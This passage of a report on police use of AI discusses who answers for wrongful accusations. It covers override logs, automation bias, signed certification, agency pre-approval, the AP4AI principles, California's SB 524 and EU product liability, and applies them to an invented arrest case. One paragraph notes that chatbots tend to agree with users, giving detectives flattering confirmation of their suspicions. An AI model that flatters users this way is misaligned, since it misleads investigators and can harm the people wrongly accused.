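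Logs can correct some of what investigators report. Suppose an officer says they always compare a phone summary with the original messages, but the log shows that they opened only 12 of the 200 messages linked in one summary before approving it. The officer's description was wrong for at least that summary. Opening all 200 would not prove that the officer read them, though spending two seconds on each would suggest that they had not read them carefully. Nowack and colleagues did not compare the investigators' answers with logs.

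A force could also use logs to measure how often reviewers overrule the software, but only if it keeps both the original output and the reviewer's decision. None of the four arrangements requires a force to publish this rate. No cybercrime unit is known to publish it regularly, although a figure could appear in an inspection report or a reply to a freedom of information request.

Human review of European airline passenger data found that at least five in six automated matches were wrong. London's Metropolitan Police publishes the number of alerts and false alerts from its live facial recognition deployments. The German federal police rejects about half of the tips it receives from NCMEC, though not always because the software was wrong.

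The usual argument for secrecy, that disclosure would help offenders, is weak for a total of rejected labels. Offenders could learn a lot from a list of the hashes or search terms police use, but very little from hearing that reviewers rejected 600 of 10,000 labels. A force might still want to keep the number private because defence lawyers would certainly ask about it.

A single rejection rate could not show whether reviewers are careful, but comparing reviewers' rates would reveal more. If a unit randomly divides 2,000 flagged files equally between two analysts, and one rejects 120 while the other rejects 10, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. At least one analyst is getting many files wrong, and a supervisor could find out which by having a third person check a sample of each analyst's files.

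## Proposals for assigning responsibility

Comparing two analysts' rejection rates can show that one of them is getting many files wrong, but not whether the analyst, the police force or the company that sold the software is responsible. Lawmakers, researchers and police bodies have suggested five main arrangements: having a named officer sign for each output, making the agency justify the tool before using it, having police follow a common set of principles, requiring disclosure and records by law, and letting injured people sue the software's maker.

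### A named officer signs for each output

The simplest proposal is that any officer who uses a software output signs for it, so that a supervisor, tribunal or court knows whom to question. Utah's SB 180 applies a version of this to police reports by requiring officers to certify that they checked an AI-assisted report for accuracy, according to the digital rights group EFF. Vendors have reason to like this arrangement. Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, for a program that drafts police reports from audio and video recordings, warns that the program's output may be inaccurate and says the tool supports professional judgement rather than replacing it.

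Some evidence suggests that having to answer for a result makes people more careful. In a flight simulation experiment published in 2000 by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasts through months of routine work.

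The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objects that the average person will not check AI output carefully on a busy day, and that Axon leaves officers responsible if something goes wrong. Axon offers an optional safeguard that inserts nonsense into drafts to make officers read them. The ACLU doubts that such safeguards are useful and says that police often don't use them. Nonsense is also much easier to spot than a wrong digit in an internet address.

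Vagle, whose September 2026 essay recounts the arrest of Angela Lipps, explains why an officer might sign without checking. Vagle calls the habit of letting a program's answer replace one's own judgement "cognitive surrender", a term from a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. Many tools present a single best answer, so the user has nothing to compare it with, and the user usually can't see how the program reached it. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. A detective who already suspects somebody and asks a chatbot whether that person's messages suggest guilt may get an agreeable answer and mistake it for a second opinion.

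Vagle argues that AI can become an "accountability sink" because everyone involved can blame the software. Lipps could prove that she was in Tennessee during the fraud in North Dakota, and ordinary police work would have established this before the arrest. The police chief said the department had since changed its AI policies. Vagle writes that the arrest was based entirely on the software's error, but also that it is unclear how much the police did to corroborate the match. If they did some checking, they may have used poor judgement rather than simply deferring to the software.

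The essay offers no detailed remedy. Its argument supports naming a responsible officer, because the police could then no longer blame the machine. But the essay also predicts that the officer will often sign off without thinking.

Requiring a signature could correct one bad incentive. Svantesson's 2023 article about courts, *Cybercrime and the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Systems for Judicial Decision-Making*, points out that a judge can blame the software after following a wrong recommendation but takes the blame alone after wrongly rejecting one. An analyst deciding whether to accept a match has the same incentive. If the analyst has to justify acceptances as well as rejections, accepting is no longer the safe option.

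The best reply to the ACLU is to have officers certify only what they can check. In the hypothetical case of the grandfather's photograph, the analyst could certify that the time in the address request matched the provider's log, including the time zone, but not that the classifier was reliable. Green similarly holds that staff who oversee algorithms should not be immune, but that how accountable they are should depend on whether the agency should have used the tool at all and whether anyone could reasonably have done the checks it expected.

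Police can also keep AI out of signed documents. San Francisco Police Department's *Interim Department Artificial Intelligence Guidance* bars staff from using AI to create anything they must attest to under penalty of perjury, including warrants and incident reports, although the chief can suspend the rule for report-writing pilot programs. The rule protects an affidavit's wording better than its facts, because a detective could write every sentence by hand and still include a name that came from faulty software.

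### The agency justifies the tool in advance

Green, who found little evidence that people can oversee algorithms reliably, proposes shifting accountability up to the leaders who decide to adopt them. An agency would have to complete two stages before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report explaining why the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses should be banned however accurate the software is, and Green mentions arguments for banning facial recognition and predictive policing on this basis. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests have shown it to be accurate and fair, and if outsiders can examine its code, training data and development.

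| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Software can make most or all of the decision | People decide, with software only if tests show that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with software only if tests show that it helps | People decide alone |

An address lookup needs little discretion, so software could do most of it, provided somebody has tested the program. Too much human involvement might make the results worse, as it did when the analyst entered the time by hand. People should decide whether a family photograph shows abuse, because the answer can depend on context that the picture doesn't contain. A classifier should assist them only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

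The agency must also provide evidence that its planned human review works. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, and then with the officers or analysts who would use the tool. If people cannot catch the software's errors in these tests, the agency must not rely on them to do so in practice. After adopting the tool, the agency must monitor how staff use it, for example by recording how often they overrule it.

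In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the tool. Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. San Diego has a similar ordinance, known as TRUST. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026) exempts technology approved under TRUST from the department's ban on generative AI. Neither city's process requires the experiments that Green proposes. He found no policy that required agencies to test people and software together before deployment.

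Svantesson's recommendations for courts also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an AI system. His "justification principle" requires them to demonstrate specific benefits, and his "precautionary principle" requires them to show that the system is safe if there is reason to suspect it could do harm. He also suggests banning AI as the final arbiter in criminal cases, allowing an appeal to a human from any AI decision, and treating decisions that nobody can explain as invalid. The ban would not have prevented the grandfather's arrest, because a human judge signed the warrant without knowing about the score or the time zone.

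The main obstacle to Green's plan is the work required, especially for small police forces. An experiment would need a couple of hundred wrong outputs to measure reviewers well, as would a test with planted errors. A force with a dozen officers cannot run such an experiment, and the delay could leave victims waiting. However, forces that buy the same tool could share one experiment, and a national body such as PoliceAI in England and Wales could run it. Green also limits the requirement to high-stakes uses.

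Software updates are harder to deal with. If a council approves a classifier in January and the vendor replaces the model in June, the January tests may no longer apply. Repeating the whole process for every update would be impractical, but the agency could run a short test after each one and return to the council if reviewers did noticeably worse than before.

Public approval identifies who made the decision, but it does not guarantee a good one, since a council under pressure over crime may approve a poor tool. Green discusses a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where the police chief had admitted that the department's facial recognition was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the staff who ran the search. A requirement to publish a justification would have made the chief defend that figure before anyone was arrested.

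### Common principles and a compliance check

AP4AI, short for Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence, is a voluntary framework for police and other security agencies. CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University in England, developed it with Europol's Innovation Lab. Other EU bodies supported the project, including the Fundamental Rights Agency. It has twelve principles:

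| Principle | What it means for a police force |
|---|---|
| Legality | Every use of AI has a basis in law |
| Universality | Accountability covers the tool's whole life and everyone involved, including suppliers |
| Pluralism | Oversight includes different groups affected by the tool |
| Transparency | Overseers get clear and accurate information |
| Independence | Overseers do not depend on the force |
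| Commitment to robust evidence | Records are good enough to judge the force by |
| Enforceability and redress | Overseers can require changes, and people who suffer harm can get a remedy |
| Compellability | Overseers can demand information and cooperation |
| Explainability | The force can explain its use of AI in terms that the people affected understand |
| Constructiveness | The force and its critics discuss problems in good faith |
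| Conduct | Staff follow professional standards |
| Learning organisation | The force changes its practice when something goes wrong |

A force applies the principles by writing an "AI Accountability Agreement" for each tool. The agreement describes the tool and its purpose, then sets out what the force will do under each principle and who is responsible. For address lookups, a force might promise to keep every request with the provider's original log (robust evidence), let an outside inspector compare 50 requests with their logs each month (independence), and tell people when it searched their homes because of a wrong lookup (redress).

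Europol and CENTRIC have also built a compliance checker, CC4AI, which helps forces assess their tools against the EU's AI Act. The Act's high-risk list probably leaves out many CSAM classifiers and tracing tools, so a force that checks one of them could find that few duties apply. The accountability agreement is more useful there because it doesn't depend on how the law classifies the tool.

AP4AI's weakness is that a force assesses itself and faces no automatic penalty for a bad result. A force also cannot fulfil some of the principles alone. It can promise to cooperate with an inspector, but only a legislature can give the inspector a legal right to demand documents. AP4AI's supporters can answer that a written promise gives outsiders something to check. If a force promised monthly inspections of its lookups and held none, a defence lawyer could show this without understanding the software.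 The case for AP4AI rests on such arguments because no published study appears to have tested whether forces that use it make fewer mistakes.

### Disclosure and retained drafts

California has written some of these record-keeping duties into law, though only for police reports. Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Penal Code section 13663*, which requires every law enforcement agency in the state to have a policy on reports written wholly or partly with AI. Under the policy, each such report must name every program used and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

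The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. A vendor may not sell or share the information the police provide, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order. The vendor may access the data to fix problems and improve its system.

The duty to keep the first draft responds to a problem EFF found when it investigated Draft One. After reviewing police reports, emails, department policies and software settings, EFF concluded that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the program had written. If the first draft is kept, a defence lawyer can compare it with the signed report. For example, if a suspect says on camera, "I never knew the password", but the signed report records that he knew it, the first draft would show whether the program made the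 mistake and the officer missed it, or the officer introduced it later.

The law covers a narrow set of tools, namely programs that draft a narrative from car or body camera recordings and programs that enhance an officer's dictated report. It probably doesn't cover a classifier's label, a summary of a seized phone, or a detective who types notes into a general chatbot. The agency has to keep the first draft but not later ones, and the audit trail need not show how long the officer spent on the review or which facts they checked. The law also sets no penalty and doesn't say whether a court should exclude a report that breaks the rules.

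There is little evidence of the law's early effects. On 31 December 2025, the day before it took effect, San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) told staff about the law and said the department did not authorise generative AI for writing reports. The June 2026 order extended the ban to search warrants and all other official documents, and barred staff from uploading official information to AI programs without explicit permission. A month later, the department asked companies about AI programs that could help officers write reports, according to McWhinney's *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (2026).

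SB 524 may have had little to do with the ban, since the reasons given in the June order are that AI output is unreliable and could expose personal details. San Diego is also only one department. Measuring the law's effect would require counting how many reports carry the disclosure, how often officers change the drafts, and how many errors remain in the signed versions.

A label and a stored draft may not make anyone read the report more carefully, but they let other people check it. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association argued that due process requires transparency and that police narratives too often become "the default truth". But many defendants plead guilty, so defence lawyers may compare few drafts closely. Supervisors could make more use of the drafts. If an officer signed 200 without changing a word, a supervisor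 would have good reason to check some against the recordings.

Police might also complain that the paperwork uses up the time the software saves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 524* (2025), notes that supporters of the software expect it to save time. However, Vagle cites a 2024 study which found that AI did not make police report writing faster. If that holds elsewhere, the software may save little time for the paperwork to use up.

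EFF calls SB 524 a good first step and says that more comprehensive regulation, or even a ban on AI-written reports, may be necessary.

### Suing the software's maker

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products first sold or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older software stays under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update can count as a new product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

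A wrongly accused person would first have to show damage of a kind the directive covers: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The directive does not list loss of liberty or reputation, and according to its preamble, purely financial loss and invasion of privacy are not enough by themselves. Someone who spent a night in a cell and lost a job would therefore have no claim on those facts alone. If the arrest caused post-traumatic stress disorder, the person could claim for the illness and for earnings lost because of it.

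Proving a defect would also be difficult. A classifier that wrongly flags one lawful picture in a thousand may be working as well as can be expected, so a single false flag would not prove a defect. The claimant would probably have to show that the tool made more errors than comparable ones, or that the maker had sold it for a purpose it could not serve. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove.

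Under the directive, the manufacturer owes the victim the same compensation even if a third party, such as a police officer, contributed to the damage. So if a defective classifier and the analyst's error about the time both caused the man's arrest and later illness, the manufacturer could still owe him full compensation. But a court would have to accept that the defect caused the harm even though an analyst, a detective and a judge had all acted in between.

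The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have covered more kinds of harm because it left national law to define damage. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

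Even if the directive had passed, it would probably not have helped most people whom police wrongly accuse. Its preamble excluded cases in which a person assessed the AI's information or advice and then caused the damage by acting on it. The Commission reasoned that the victim could trace such harm to that person in the ordinary way. Nearly every arrest that follows human review fits this exclusion, so an analyst's quick look at the photograph could have put the man's claim outside the directive. The Commission's reasoning also seems too optimistic, because the man knows that officers arrested him but may not know that an analyst looked up his address or that a classifier was involved.

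Product liability is therefore a poor fit for false accusations, but people can still bring other claims. EU data protection law for police gives people a right to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by unlawful processing. It also requires police to take reasonable steps to prevent the use of inaccurate data. Under these rules, the man arrested because of the wrong time zone would have a stronger claim against the police force than against the company that made the classifier.

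A 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Kočner v Europol*, makes it easier to claim compensation for unlawful data processing when several bodies are involved. Slovak police had given Europol phones belonging to the businessman Marián Kočner, and intimate messages from them later appeared in the press. The Court awarded him €2,000 and held that Europol and the member state were jointly liable for unlawful processing during their cooperation, so he did not have to prove which of them was responsible for the leak.

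### Who would answer in the grandfather's case

The table applies each proposal to the six steps of the invented case, assuming the proposal was in force where the case happened. It shows only what each proposal would add to ordinary law, under which the detective, for example, already answers for a false affidavit.

| Step | Named officer | Green's agency approval | AP4AI | SB 524 | EU product liability |
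|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The classifier flags the photograph | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Vendor or provider, if the classifier is defective and the harm is covered |
| 2. The provider reports it unopened | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Probably nobody |
| 3. The clearing house forwards it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Probably nobody |
| 4. The analyst accepts the label and enters the wrong time | Analyst | Police leaders, for relying on untested review | Whoever the force's agreement names | Nobody | Maker of the lookup software, if it is defective |
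| 5. The detective swears the affidavit and the judge signs | Detective | Police leaders, for allowing unchecked outputs in affidavits | The force, but not the judge | Nobody | Nobody |
| 6. The officer makes the arrest | Nobody new | Nobody new | The force, if its agreement covers arrests | The officer, for any AI-drafted report of the arrest | Nobody |

Four of the five proposals concern the police, so they have no effect until the report reaches the analyst. By then the classifier has made its mistake and the provider has decided not to open the file. SB 524 would apply only if the arresting officer used a program such as Draft One to write the arrest report. The arrest report would then disclose that AI had drafted it, but not how the police came to suspect the man.

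Green's proposal could cover the early steps indirectly. A council could approve the police's system for handling CyberTips on condition that an analyst treats every unopened report as unverified and compares the times before looking up an address. Police leaders would then be accountable for ignoring the condition. The provider would still not have to explain to the council why it set the limit at 0.90 or why it sent the report unopened.

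None of the proposals clearly makes anyone responsible for step 3, even if the clearing house's form makes an unchecked flag look like a confirmed one. *Justice by algorithm* (Cilevičs, 2020), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, warned that agencies relying on one another's work in sequence could produce effects that nobody foresaw. It recommended a register of all AI used in the public sector, which governments would consult to identify such combined effects. Such a register would list the police's triage software but not a private provider's classifier.

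Joint liability, as in *Kočner*, would suit this chain better, because the arrested man could claim from any of the organisations and leave them to divide the cost. But that ruling covers only Europol and the member states. Extending joint liability to providers and clearing houses would require new legislation, and in the United States it would conflict with the law that protects providers from most claims over their reports.
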